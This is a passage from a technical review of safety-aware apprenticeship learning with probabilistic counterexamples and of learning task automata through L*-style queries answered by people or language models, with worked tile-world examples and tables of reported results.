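In the first test, the agent had to travel from the upper-left corner of an 8 × 8 grid to the lower-right, with a 20% chance of moving randomly on each step. The expert followed the optimal policy for the true reward, and this policy had a 24.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell within 64 steps. Zhou and Li used 10,000 demonstrations, all of which reached the goal without entering an unsafe cell. About 2,460 of 10,000 unselected 64-step runs would have been unsafe, so the demonstrations were presumably selected from the successful runs.

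Ordinary apprenticeship learning gave high rewards to the goal but did not distinguish the unsafe cells from other low-reward cells. The resulting policy had an 82.6% probability of entering an unsafe cell. With counterexamples, this risk fell to 19.0% for p* = 20% and 4.2% for p* = 5%. Both are below the expert's own risk, which would not be expected from imitation alone. Zhou and Li also report that the reward learned for p* = 20% assigned low values to the unsafe cells, though they judged this by comparing maps.

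The other two tests used standard control problems with 2,000 safe demonstrations each. In cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. A state is unsafe if the pole leans at least 20° to one side while the cart is at least 0.3 units off-centre on the same side. In mountain-car, an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley within 66 steps and obey a speed limit near both edges.

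| Policy | Cart-pole: risk | Cart-pole: steps upright | Mountain-car: risk | Mountain-car: steps to top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 49.1% | 165 | 69.2% | 54 |
| p* = 60% | | | 43.4% | 57 |
| p* = 50% | | | 47.2% | 55 |
| p* = 40% | | | 29.3% | 61 |
| p* = 30% | 17.2% | 121 | 18.9% | 64 |
| p* = 25% | 9.3% | 136 | | |
| p* = 20% | 17.2% | 122 | 4.9% | fails |
| p* = 15% | 6.9% | 118 | | |
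| p* = 10% | 7.2% | 136 | | |
| p* = 5% | 0.04% | 83 | | |
| Safest possible | 0.0% | 8 | 0.0% | fails |

Every checked policy met its limit. In cart-pole, Zhou and Li call performance at limits between 30% and 10% comparable to the unchecked policy's, although the pole stayed up for 18% to 28% fewer steps. With a 5% limit, it stayed up half as long as under the unchecked policy. The safest policy lets the pole fall before the cart can drift off-centre.

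The search does not always find the best safe policy. The cart-pole policy for p* = 10% had a lower risk than the one for p* = 30% and kept the pole up for longer. The 10% policy also satisfies the 30% limit, so the run with the looser limit missed a better policy.

In mountain-car with p* = 20%, the car passed the check but never reached the top. The PCTL property does not cover reaching the top, so the check cannot detect this failure. The check also does not show whether the 20% limit makes the task impossible or the algorithm failed to find a good policy. A multi-objective query can settle this for a given model by computing the highest probability of reaching the top among policies that stay within the limit.

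With 64 states, one round of the algorithm took about 1.4 seconds, nearly all of it for model checking. With 1,024 states it took 3.3 seconds, and with 4,096 states 57 seconds, so 50 rounds at the largest size would take about 47 minutes. Generating a counterexample took only 1.6 of the 57 seconds, but Zhou and Li warn that it can require a lot of computation when p* is large, because there may be many paths. They suggest stopping the collection of paths at a lower total probability.

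### Later uses of probabilistic counterexamples

*Safety-Aware Multi-Agent Apprenticeship Learning* (Zhao, 2022), a master's project report, extends the algorithm to several agents. In an 8 × 8 grid with two agents, the risks fell from 92% and 87% to 34% and 26%, both still above the 25% limit. Computation was much slower because the two agents' state counts multiply. A 16 × 16 grid has 65,536 joint states, and one round took about 1 hour and 46 minutes.

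Other researchers have used counterexamples to change a policy directly. The method in Ji and Filieri's *Probabilistic Counterexample Guidance for Safer Reinforcement Learning* (2023) starts without a model or demonstrations. An agent explores, and a program builds a simplified model from what the agent has seen. If that model violates the safety limit, the program extracts a small part that is enough to show the violation. The agent then practises offline in this part and is penalised whenever it reaches an unsafe state. In preliminary experiments, this reduced violations during later exploration by an average of 40.3% compared with standard learning algorithms and 29.1% compared with earlier related methods.

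In *Formal Policy Learning from Demonstrations for Reachability Properties*, Ravanbakhsh, Sankaranarayanan and Seshia (2019) send each counterexample back to the demonstrator, which is another controller. Their algorithm finds a state on the failed run where the learned policy disagreed with the demonstrator, and adds the actions the demonstrator accepts in that state to the training data. Their verifier is a falsifier, so after a million or more trials without a failure they conclude only that the policy "likely" satisfies the property.

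*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) compared ways to repair a controller after a verifier finds the regions where it fails. Among the methods that ended with a safety certificate, ReachECO was faster than fine-tuning on the failures and changed the controller's behaviour less. Repair can make a controller safe without changing the reward that produced it, so a new agent trained on that reward could have the original fault.

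### One policy in one model

Even when counterexamples change the reward, as in Zhou and Li's algorithm, the certificate covers only the returned policy. If the algorithm returns its starting policy, that policy may not be optimal for any reward the algorithm learned.

The certificate also depends on the model's accuracy. For cart-pole and mountain-car, Zhou and Li calculated the risks in models built from sampled data, but measured the number of steps in the original simulators. Small model errors can add up over a long run. If the model assigns 0.1% of the probability to the wrong next states in every state, the true risk over 200 steps could differ from the calculated risk by up to 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18 percentage points.

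Even if the model is accurate, policies other than the one checked may earn the same reward and be unsafe. The tile reward has no term for water, so "dc" and "wc" both earn 6.9. If both routes are available, one solver may return "dc", which satisfies the drying rule, and another may return "wc", which violates it. Checking only the first solver's policy would not reveal that the same reward also allows a violation.

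Near-optimal policies matter too, because training often stops short of the optimum. Suppose the learned penalty for lava were 0.1 instead of 2. The route "lc" would then earn 6.8, only 1.4% less than "dc". The optimal policy would pass a check for lava, but an agent trained to within 2% of the optimum might cross the lava. Zhou and Li's objective gives some protection because it pushes the scores of safe candidates above those of known counterexamples, but it does not establish a margin over unsafe policies that the search did not find.

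A larger penalty can make the optimal policy safe, but in a random environment it may have to be enormous, because an unlikely accident barely affects the expected reward. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) modifies the reward using the lowest probability of any path of a given length. If the least likely event at each step has probability 1/32, a ten-step path could have a probability as low as 10⁻¹⁵. The resulting guarantee covers only optimal policies, not slightly suboptimal ones.

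The same reward can also produce a different policy when the environment changes, as happened when Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues removed a charger. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of assumptions about how demonstrators behave, a reward that fits all the demonstrations from one environment can be as wrong as the paper's measure allows under a different transition function, even if the two transition functions are almost identical. The same is true of discount factors.

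The discount factor gives the simpler explanation. Take any function Φ of the state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′. Under the discount factor γ, the added terms cancel along every trajectory except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so the demonstrator would behave identically with or without the addition. If an agent later uses a different factor γ₂, the terms no longer cancel. The state reached after t steps now contributes an extra

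γ₂^(t−1) · (γ − γ₂) · Φ(s_t).

Since Φ can be arbitrarily large, even a tiny difference between γ and γ₂ can change which policy is best. Restricting the reward to a few known features, as Zhou and Li do, rules out many choices of Φ, but perhaps not all.

Demonstrations in more than one environment can remove much of this ambiguity. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a sufficient condition for a reward to transfer to any transition law, which requires at least two experts acting under sufficiently different laws. Its condition for a single expert covers only local changes to the transition law.

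In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose which environment the next demonstration comes from. The learner first cycles through the available environments, then picks whichever would be most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. The resulting rewards transferred as well as the baselines' but required up to five times fewer demonstrations. The theory assumes known features and an expert with a known degree of randomness, although an extension covers experts who don't fit this description.

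A reward that transfers perfectly can still lead to an unsafe policy. The policy does what the expert would do in the new environment, and the expert in the grid world had a 24.6% risk. The engineer therefore has to compute and check a new policy for every model of interest. At 1,024 states, this takes only a few seconds per model, but the checks don't cover environments that nobody thought to model.

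### Checking every near-optimal policy

In a later paper, *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhou and Li (2024) define a task-aligned reward as one under which every acceptable policy outscores every unacceptable one. They point out that even the expert's own reward may fail this standard and still have an acceptable optimal policy. Their method trains a policy to do well under a set of candidate rewards, so its output is again a policy.

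Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, require only that every deterministic policy within ε of the optimum be admissible. In their main setting, an admissible policy takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. This requirement resembles the earlier inclusion check, with near-optimal policies in place of accepted traces. They prove that the smallest change to a reward that meets it is NP-hard to find, even approximately. This result is about repairing a reward, and checking one can be much easier.

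For a limit on risk, the corresponding check finds the highest probability of a violation among all near-optimal policies:

worst(δ) = max { P(unsafe within 64 steps under π) : expected reward of π ≥ V* − δ },

where V* is the highest expected reward and δ is the shortfall that the engineer is willing to allow. If worst(δ) ≤ p*, every policy within δ of the optimum satisfies the property.

In the original tile example, a robot that takes the lava route with probability q and the safe route otherwise earns 6.9 − 2q on average, so it can cross lava with probability δ/2 and stay within δ of the optimum. The worst risk is 5% for δ = 0.1 and 20% for δ = 0.4. With a lava penalty of only 0.1, the worst risk at δ = 0.1 is 100%.

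Checking only deterministic policies would miss the 5% in this example, because a deterministic policy either takes the lava route or doesn't. *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) shows that policies that balance several objectives may need both randomness and memory. Memory matters here because a policy that has already touched lava can go back to earning as much reward as possible.

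Existing methods can compute worst(δ) for a finite model. In *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues define a "numerical query" that maximises the probability of one property while keeping an expected reward above a limit. They reduce it to a linear program, which can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the model. They developed the query for designing controllers and verifying large systems in parts, but it doesn't depend on where the reward came from. According to PRISM's *Multi-objective properties*, the tool supports such queries, including ones with a step limit.

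A learned reward may need to be converted first. PRISM's multi-objective queries accept rewards on transitions but not on states, and Forejt and colleagues assume positive, undiscounted rewards with finite totals. Zhou and Li's rewards are discounted, belong to states and can be negative. An engineer can copy the model for each step, multiply the rewards in the copy for step t by γ^t, and move them onto the transitions. Adding the same constant to every reward beforehand makes them positive without changing the ranking of policies. After the last step, a final transition adds the best discounted reward still available from the state reached. For the 8 × 8 grid and 64 steps, this gives 4,160 states, not counting any added to process the query.

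The choice of δ is partly arbitrary. Instead of fixing it in advance, the engineer can have PRISM approximate the whole trade-off curve between learned reward and risk, then read off how far an agent can fall below the optimum before it might exceed p*.

The result can be very pessimistic because the worst policy uses all of its permitted shortfall to cause violations, and a trained agent has no particular reason to do that. A high worst(δ) shows that the reward does little to discourage violations, but it does not predict how often a real agent will commit them.

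A less pessimistic check uses what Gross and colleagues call a permissive policy, which allows several actions in each state. Model checking it gives the lowest and highest risk across all ways of choosing among those actions. The engineer could allow every action whose long-term value is within η of the best action's. Any policy that follows these choices loses at most η/(1 − γ) in total, which is 100η for Zhou and Li's discount factor of 0.99. With η = 0, the check covers all ties between optimal actions, so it would catch the route "wc". It would not cover the robot that takes the lava route 5% of the time, because that choice loses 2 each time.

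## Repairing a specification with counterexamples and yes-or-no questions

A counterexample shows that two things disagree, but not which of them is wrong. Suppose a model checker reports that candidate A, "reach a charger and never touch lava", accepts "wc" although the drying rule forbids it. Candidate A may be too permissive, or the rule may be too strict. The robot may also never have been wet, because a sensor mistook a shiny floor for water.

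### Deciding what is at fault

Engineers at Philips faced a similar problem when they replaced an old software component with a new one, as D'Souza describes in *Model Learning* (2020), a lecture that reproduces parts of a review by Frits Vaandrager. They learned an automaton for each component, and a program searched for an input on which the two automata differed. The engineers then ran that input on both components. If a component did not behave like its automaton, they refined the automaton. Otherwise the components themselves differed, and the engineers changed whichever one had responded unsatisfactorily.

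The replay showed whether the automata were accurate, but someone still had to judge which response was unsatisfactory. A learned task specification needs the same two steps. The engineer shows a person the trajectory and asks whether the trace describes it correctly, then whether the behaviour is acceptable. For "wc", the answers point to different repairs:

| What the person sees | Verdict | What to repair |
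|---|---|---|
| The robot drives through water, then charges | Unacceptable | The specification, which accepts "wc" |
| The robot drives through water, then charges | Acceptable | The property, which forbids "wc" |
| The robot crosses a shiny dry floor, then charges | Either | The event labels |
| The robot makes a move that the real floor does not allow | Either | The environment model |

The order of the questions matters. Someone who watches the robot cross a shiny floor and charge will probably call this behavior acceptable. If the program records that answer as a verdict on "wc", the next repair may remove a correct drying rule.

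Most methods cannot repair the labels because they take the labelling function as given. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) presents a method that learns the labels and the reward machine together from an expert's behaviour. If the expert acts differently in the same place after two different histories, the histories must have led to different machine states. For example, if a robot heads straight for the charger after crossing one floor but detours to the dryer after crossing another, the difference between the floors matters. The method needs a lot of data to guarantee a correct result. A sufficient history length is the number of environment states times the square of the maximum number of machine states, which is 400 steps for 16 tiles and five machine states.

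A perception problem can also look like a misunderstood task. In Chen and colleagues' simulated kitchen tests, a learned skill for cooking a potato failed because of the camera's perspective. Adding an action that changed the view fixed the skill.

### Learning again from one more example

If the specification is at fault, the simplest repair is to add the trace to the labelled examples and learn again. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, describe this process for LTLf formulas. A program finds the smallest formula that fits all the examples so far. If the formula is wrong, someone supplies a counterexample, and the program searches again, allowing larger formulas when no smaller one fits.

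One counterexample is rarely enough to determine the repair. Marking "wc" as unacceptable eliminates candidate A, but "reach a charger and touch neither lava nor water" also fits the examples, and its formula is shorter than the intended one. That formula wrongly rejects "wdc", so the loop needs another counterexample.

The loop uses only equivalence queries. Answering one requires deciding whether the current hypothesis is exactly right and giving a counterexample if it is not. A membership query is much easier to answer because it only requires deciding whether one given trace is acceptable.

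### Angluin's L∗ algorithm

Angluin (1987), in *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples*, combined the two kinds of query in an algorithm called L∗, which finds the smallest DFA for the target. L∗ keeps an observation table in which each row represents the beginning of a trace and each column represents a continuation. An entry is 1 if the beginning followed by the continuation is acceptable, and 0 if not. L∗ fills in the entries using membership queries.

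If two beginnings have different rows, some continuation is acceptable after one but not after the other, so they must lead to different states of the DFA. The algorithm builds a hypothesis, with one state for each distinct row, once the table meets two conditions:

- **Closed.** Adding one letter to any beginning gives a row that the table already has as a state. If not, the algorithm adds the longer beginning as a new state.
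- **Consistent.** If two beginnings have the same row, they still have the same row after any one letter. If not, the algorithm adds a column that separates them.

For the tile task, the algorithm first queries the empty trace and the four single letters, of which only "c" is acceptable. Since "c" has a new row, it becomes a second state, and the algorithm queries "cl", "cc", "cw" and "cd". These nine answers are enough to build a first hypothesis with two states, which accepts a trace if the robot has visited a charger and has not touched lava since.

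A model checker can test this hypothesis against G ¬l and return "lc", which the person confirms is unacceptable. The algorithm then adds "l" and "lc" as beginnings. The rows for "l" and the empty trace were identical, but going on to a charger is acceptable after the empty trace and not after "l". The algorithm therefore adds the column "c", which also separates "c" from "cw", because "cc" is acceptable and "cwc" is not. The second hypothesis has four states.

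It still treats "w" like "l", as though water before the first charge were as bad as lava. This mistake makes the hypothesis too strict, so it satisfies all three stated properties. It also accepts "cw" and "cwdc", so the vacuity checks raise no warning. The counterexample has to be a trace that the hypothesis wrongly rejects, and a demonstration of "wdc" provides one. The algorithm responds by adding the column "dc", which separates the last two states:

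| Beginning | Then nothing | Then "c" | Then "dc" | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty trace | 0 | 1 | 1 | dry, not charged |
| c | 1 | 1 | 1 | dry, charged |
| cw | 1 | 0 | 1 | wet, charged |
| w | 0 | 0 | 1 | wet, not charged |
| l | 0 | 0 | 0 | failed |

The third hypothesis has these five states and matches the intended task.

Every counterexample adds at least one state to the hypothesis, which never has more states than the smallest correct DFA. If that DFA has n states, L∗ produces at most n − 1 wrong hypotheses, or four for the tile task. The run above produced only two because the first counterexample added two states. D'Souza gives the size of the table as O(m²n² + mn³), where m is the length of the longest counterexample.

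By the end of this run, the table covers 83 different traces. Two were counterexamples, so someone had to judge the other 81. A later improvement by Rivest and Schapire adds one well-chosen column for each counterexample instead of adding all its beginnings as rows, which reduces the table to 53 traces. If the engineer trusts the property G ¬l, a program can reject the 22 traces that contain lava. The person has already demonstrated one of the remaining 31, which leaves 30 questions.

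### Replacing the equivalence query

Someone who can easily say whether a wet robot may charge might not know whether a five-state automaton accepts exactly the right traces. In *The QSM Algorithm and Its Application to Software Behavior Model Induction*, Dupont, Lambeau and colleagues (2008) call it "unrealistic" to expect an end user to answer equivalence queries, and note that Angluin also doubted such a teacher would be available. Their algorithm uses only membership queries.

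According to *Automata Learning and Identification of the Support of Language Models*, no algorithm can exactly identify every DFA in polynomial time using membership queries alone. For example, if a task accepts only one ten-tile route, the learner must ask about that exact route to distinguish the task from one that accepts nothing, and there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, routes of that length.

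Most systems therefore keep the equivalence query but approximate the answer. *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries* (2025) describes the standard substitute, in which the learner draws traces at random and checks whether the hypothesis classifies them correctly. Engineers who learn models of software often use a systematic test suite instead. According to D'Souza's lecture, a finite suite can be complete, but only if the engineer assumes a limit on the number of states in the target. Running a model checker first can reduce the number of tests, as it did with "lc", but it cannot find a trace like "wdc".

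Answers to queries can also come from attempting the task. *Active Task-Inference-Guided Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Memarian, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses L∗ inside a method that learns a reward. To answer a membership query, a demonstrator carries out a sequence of subgoals, and the environment indicates whether this completed the task. For an equivalence query, the algorithm combines the hypothesis DFA with the environment, learns a reward from the successful demonstrations and computes a policy. If the policy succeeds often enough, the algorithm stops. Otherwise, it simulates runs until it finds one that the DFA classifies wrongly.

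The hardest of the three navigation tasks was to visit regions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 0 in that order, with any deviation counting as failure. One intermediate DFA accepted the correct sequence but also accepted 0, 2, 0, 1, 2, 3, 0, because it did not treat a wrong turn as permanent failure. The algorithm found a correct DFA for each task in at most three rounds. In ten new environments, its policy completed the hardest task 96% of the time. A method that tracked only which regions had been visited completed it 11% of the time, because it could not represent the second visit to region 0. On the easiest task, the two methods' success rates were 95% and 93%.

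In these experiments, the environment already contained a test for success, which most real tasks lack. The stopping rule also measures the policy rather than the DFA, so a policy that never enters water could succeed every time even if the DFA were wrong about wet robots. Finally, the method records a "no" when a sequence is impossible to execute. On a map where a wall blocks the dryer, it would record "wdc" as a failure, and the DFA would be wrong on any map without the wall.

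### Language models that answer the questions

A language model can answer dozens of membership queries, which would tire a person, if someone describes the task in words. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2025), in *L∗LM*, tested this on the original version of the tile task. They described the task to a small open model, Mixtral-8x7B, and supplied two demonstrations. In some runs they left out the drying rule, so the model had no access to it.

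The model can answer "unsure" as well as "yes" or "no", because without that option it would often express uncertainty in its reasoning and then give a definite answer anyway. If the answer is "unsure", the learner moves on to another question. A cache stores the yes-or-no answers, and the specification search from the 2021 paper infers further labels from the demonstrations. For instance, if the robot takes a long way round to dry off, the search infers that the direct route is probably unacceptable.

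Using the language model and the demonstrations together worked better than using either alone. Without the language model, the search never found a DFA that scored as well as the correct one within the limit on rounds. Scores improved with more questions per round, and many runs found exactly the right DFA. The demonstrations still mattered, because even when the description included all the rules, the learner needed 5 to 15 rounds of corrections from them.

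L∗ did worse than a learner that asked only about traces on which two small candidates disagreed. Many of L∗'s questions made little difference to the result, but each one gave the model another chance to make a mistake. L∗ also cannot use "unsure" answers, so the researchers had to count them as "no".

In a separate test on seven simple languages of zeros and ones, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo got a median of 33% of questions wrong. Current models are far stronger and would surely do better, but no model can work out a drying rule from a description that mentions only lava and chargers.

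### CEDAR: a model, a simulator and a person

In Chen and colleagues' CEDAR, the Minecraft system that combines a skill automaton with a constraint automaton, a language model first picks a small alphabet from 1,429 actions, objects and events that the simulator can execute or detect. The model then answers membership queries about the instruction, and the learner stores the model's first answer to each query.

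For skills, execution replaces the equivalence query. The agent follows the shortest path through the automaton to an accepting state. If a step fails, the agent disables that step and looks for another path. When no path is left, the failed trace becomes a counterexample that the automaton should reject. The agent also records a counterexample if it reaches an accepting state without achieving the goal. Labels from counterexamples override the language model's stored answers.

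Chen and colleagues introduced errors into correct skill automata to test how well execution finds faults. The agent detected them 94% of the time on average, but only 49% for emerald ore. Long counterexamples were also harder to find than short ones.

Execution is less useful for constraints. An agent that works through the night may collect plenty of diamonds, and nothing in the game shows that the user wanted it to sleep. A person can therefore correct an ambiguous constraint by annotating a trajectory, giving a demonstration or writing out a trace. One of the paper's authors supplied all of these corrections:

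| Constraint | Human counterexamples | States in the final DFA |
|---|---|---|
| Sleep at night | 8 | 9 |
| Mine minerals only at night | 5 | 5 |
| Stay in the windswept forest | 4 | 2 |

With correct membership answers, L∗ would need at most one counterexample for a two-state DFA and four for a five-state DFA. The forest and mining constraints required more counterexamples, probably because the language model answered some membership questions wrongly.

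In the diamond-pickaxe test, CEDAR's code-writing rivals were Voyager and CodeAct, each with and without a runtime check for the sleep constraint. The counts are out of five trials:

| Agent | Found a diamond | Kept the constraint | Both, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Voyager with check | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| CodeAct | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| CodeAct with check | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| CEDAR | 5 | 5 | 5 |

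The second row cannot be right, because if Voyager found a diamond in four of five trials and satisfied the constraint in two, it must have done both in at least one. CEDAR would still be well ahead, but the paper's 95% confidence interval for CEDAR's success rate is 48% to 100%.

It is also unclear how much CEDAR benefited from human help. The paper states that the comparison with code-writing agents used no human counterexamples. However, the sleep constraint it lists alongside the diamond skill has nine states, the same number as the one that needed eight corrections. If they are the same automaton, CEDAR benefited from a person's corrections to the constraint, while the code-writing agents had at most one check written by experts.

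CEDAR makes more language-model queries than Voyager at the start but fewer later, because it can reuse the automata it has already learned. In a separate test that ended with finding a diamond, CEDAR had made 18 queries by the time it collected its first logs, compared with Voyager's 4. By the time it reached the diamond, CEDAR had made 37 queries, compared with Voyager's 75.

### When the answers are wrong

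L∗ assumes that every answer is correct. If each answer has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all 81 answers in the tile example are right is about 1.6%. With the 30 questions left after the two shortcuts, it rises to 21%. A single wrong answer can create a state that should not exist, and filling in that state's transitions takes further questions.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly and taking the majority answer does not help if the model gets that question wrong more than half the time. If it answers correctly 40% of the time, a majority vote over 101 attempts will be right only about 2% of the time. Chen, Trivedi and Velasquez (2026) call such errors persistent in *Towards Persistent Noise-Tolerant Active Learning of Regular Languages with Class Query*, and found them when they asked GPT-4o mini whether binary numbers were divisible by three.

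CAPAL, the learning algorithm inside CEDAR, tolerates errors by comparing many answers at once. To decide whether two beginnings lead to the same state, it adds the same range of endings to both and counts how often the answers differ. If the state is the same, two answers differ only when exactly one of them is wrong. At an error rate η, this happens with probability 2η(1 − η), or 18% for η = 0.1. CAPAL treats the states as the same unless the answers differ more often than this, with some allowance for chance.

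The comparison can fail to separate states that differ on only a few endings. If one ending in ten separates "l" from "w", their answers would differ about 24% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from 18% with a small sample. CAPAL therefore depends on counterexamples to supply endings such as "dc" and to correct states that it has wrongly marked as accepting or rejecting.

Chen and colleagues compared CAPAL with L∗ using several ways of getting answers from GPT-4o:

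| How the model answered | Wrong answers | Exactly right DFAs, L∗ | Exactly right DFAs, CAPAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 15.6% | 7% | 25% |
| After step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 39% | 57% |
| Reasoning, then a second check | 4.4% | 43% | 68% |
| Reasoning, with contrasting examples | 4.7% | 54% | 82% |
| By writing a program that answers | 1.3% | 68% | 93% |

The paper describes a collection of 200 automata, but every success rate is a multiple of 1/28, so these results probably come from a smaller set. Even so, better answers helped both algorithms, and CAPAL did better than L∗ with every method.

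Writing a program worked best for CAPAL but never produced an adequate DFA in the L∗LM experiments. This may be because a short description could capture CAPAL's automata, whereas the L∗LM tile task depended partly on demonstrations that the language model did not see. A program written from an incomplete description gives the same wrong answer every time, so its errors are structured rather than random. *Analyzing Robustness of Angluin's L∗ Algorithm in Presence of Noise* (2023) found that L∗ with random tests coped well with random errors but poorly with structured ones.

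CAPAL's guarantee assumes that the equivalence query returns a valid counterexample for every wrong hypothesis. When Chen and colleagues made the query miss up to 10% of counterexamples, CAPAL still typically found the right DFA in 80% to 95% of runs. They did not test counterexamples with the wrong label, which a person might well supply.

If someone accepts the trace "wc" one day and rejects it the next, no DFA can agree with both labels, and the version space becomes empty. The program could keep the later label, but it is safer to show the person both trajectories, because they may have changed their mind or made a slip, or the trajectories may differ in a way that the trace does not record. CAPAL deals with a less direct conflict, in which two different counterexamples reach the same state but have different labels. Both labels can be right, so CAPAL looks for a way to split the state.

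A mistaken counterexample can do more damage than a mistaken membership answer, because the algorithm treats it as correct. Suppose the person accidentally marks "cwc" as acceptable. The learner must then accept a robot that charges, gets wet and charges again without drying, even though it must reject "wc". It may add states to make this exception, and the specification would then describe a task that nobody wants.

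The engineer can catch this kind of mistake by checking each new label against the stated properties. The label "cwc" contradicts the drying rule, so the person can recheck it before the learner uses it. This only works if the property and the label come from different understandings of the task. Chen and colleagues warn that the language model and the person may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way, and then neither will produce a counterexample that exposes the error.

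The same can happen after a single wrong answer. In the tile example, the second hypothesis treated water before the first charge as fatal, and only "wdc" showed that it was too strict. If the person had misread that trajectory and rejected it, the answer would have agreed with the hypothesis. With no other counterexample, L∗ would have stopped and returned the overly strict hypothesis.

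## Choosing which trajectories to show

L∗ needs many labels because it fills in every entry of its table, even when the answer is almost certain. A learner that keeps a list of candidate specifications can be more selective. If all the candidates accept "ddc", for instance, a "yes" from the person eliminates none of them. The learner can instead show a distinguishing trace, which one candidate accepts and another rejects. Either answer eliminates at least one candidate.

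### Finding a trace on which two candidates differ

The traces that exactly one of two candidates accepts form the symmetric difference of their languages:

L(S₁) △ L(S₂) = (L(S₁) \ L(S₂)) ∪ (L(S₂) \ L(S₁)).

A program can search this set as it would for an inclusion check, except that a pair of states now counts as accepting if exactly one of them accepts. The first accepting pair it reaches gives a shortest distinguishing trace. If it reaches none, the candidates are equivalent and no query is needed.

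The DFA for candidate A, "reach a charger and never touch lava", has three states and the DFA for the intended task has five, so their product has 15 pairs of states. The search can reach six of these pairs. Only one of the six is accepting, and it combines A's "charged" state with the intended task's "failed" state. The unique shortest trace that leads there is "wc", water then charger.

The symmetric difference covers errors in both directions, whereas an inclusion check finds only traces that a specification wrongly accepts. This matters for candidates that are too strict. Suppose five candidates fit the demonstrations "c" and "dc":

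| Candidate | lc | cw | wc | wdc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: charge | accept | accept | accept | accept |
| A: charge, no lava | reject | accept | accept | accept |
| Charge, no lava, no water | reject | reject | reject | reject |
| Charge, no lava, never charge after water | reject | accept | reject | reject |
| Intended task | reject | accept | reject | accept |

A learner that always compares the two simplest remaining candidates would ask about "lc", "cw", "wc" and "wdc" in turn, and each answer would eliminate one candidate. The learner could halve the number of questions by choosing traces that divide the list evenly. If it starts with "wc", the person's "no" eliminates A and B. The trace "wdc" then separates the intended task from the other two.

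### Roy and Huang's learner

Roy and Huang use distinguishing traces to learn LTLf formulas without equivalence queries. Their learner works as follows:

1. Ask for labels on ten initial traces.
2. List the smallest formulas that agree with every label. These form the version space, and one of the smallest becomes the hypothesis.
3. Choose a rival from the version space and search for a trace that distinguishes it from the hypothesis. If none exists, discard the rival without asking anything.
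4. Otherwise, ask the person to label the trace and remove every formula that disagrees with the answer. If the hypothesis is one of them, the rival takes its place.
5. When no remaining rival differs from the hypothesis, add the formulas of the next size and continue up to a fixed limit.

If the target is within the size limit and every answer is correct, the learner will end with a formula equivalent to the target. This is because a correct label never removes the target, and the learner stops only when all remaining formulas are equivalent to the hypothesis. In the worst case, the number of questions after the initial sample is one less than the number of non-equivalent formulas, which could be in the millions.

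In practice, the number of questions was far smaller. Roy and Huang tested 20 target formulas on free traces, where any sequence of events can occur, and 16 in their four test environments. A simulated teacher answered every question correctly. The learner ran five times on each target and identified it every time. It asked an average of 16.2 questions on free traces and 12.5 in environments, including the initial sample. For the largest targets on free traces, it generated an average of 3.9 million formulas and asked 20.9 questions.

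The paper subtracts the ten initial traces and reports 6.2 and 2.5 further questions. The second figure is probably too low because some environment runs used only five questions in total. The initial sample in those runs presumably contained repeats that the researchers counted once.

These results come from comparing the hypothesis with every rival. Roy and Huang also tried a shortcut in which the learner compares only the three highest-ranked rivals in each round and stops after a round without a question. The results then depended on the ranking:

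| Rivals shown first | Free traces: targets found, of 100 | Environments: targets found, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest formulas | 92 | 40 |
| Closest to the hypothesis | 64 | 40 |
| Farthest from the hypothesis | 100 | 41 |
| Most even split | 100 | 64 |

Here, the distance between two formulas is the share of 200 sample traces on which they disagree. Starting with the closest rivals is meant to catch subtle misunderstandings, but these rivals are often the hypothesis written differently. If the hypothesis is F c, its nearest rivals include c ∨ F c, X c ∨ F c and F(c ∧ F c), which are all equivalent to it. A shortlist of these three produces no question, so the learner stops, even if the right formula is further down the list.

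Environments make this worse because formulas that differ in general may agree on every feasible trace. In the taxi environment, "deliver the passenger" and "pick up the passenger, then deliver them" are indistinguishable, since no delivery can happen without a pickup. The full comparison discarded about 300 equivalent rivals per environment run, compared with 12 to 20 on free traces. These checks take computing time but don't take up the person's time. The full comparison required at most 3.8 more questions on average than the shortcut, which seems a small increase given that it found the target every time.

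With the full comparison, the order of rivals changed the average number of questions by no more than 3%. Even ranking rivals by how equally their traces split the version space made little difference. That ranking uses only one short trace for each rival, so it can miss a trace that would split the space better.

The main limitation is the size of the formulas. Roy and Huang count the operators and predicates in a formula, and their largest targets had size 7. Raising the size limit from 8 to 9 produced 31.4 million formulas in one run, which took 70 seconds and 3.4 GB of memory. Without a "weak until" operator, the drying rule has size 9 and the full tile task has size 15, unless a shorter equivalent exists. The drying rule is therefore barely small enough for the method to learn, and only if the engineer had already written down the other two requirements.

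The experiments also set the size limit one above the target's size, which an engineer would not know. If the limit is too low, the version space may become empty, which reveals the problem. If it does not become empty, the learner may return a wrong formula that fits every answer. Hints in ordinary language can reduce the number of questions but do not remove this limitation.

### Choosing the map as well as the trace

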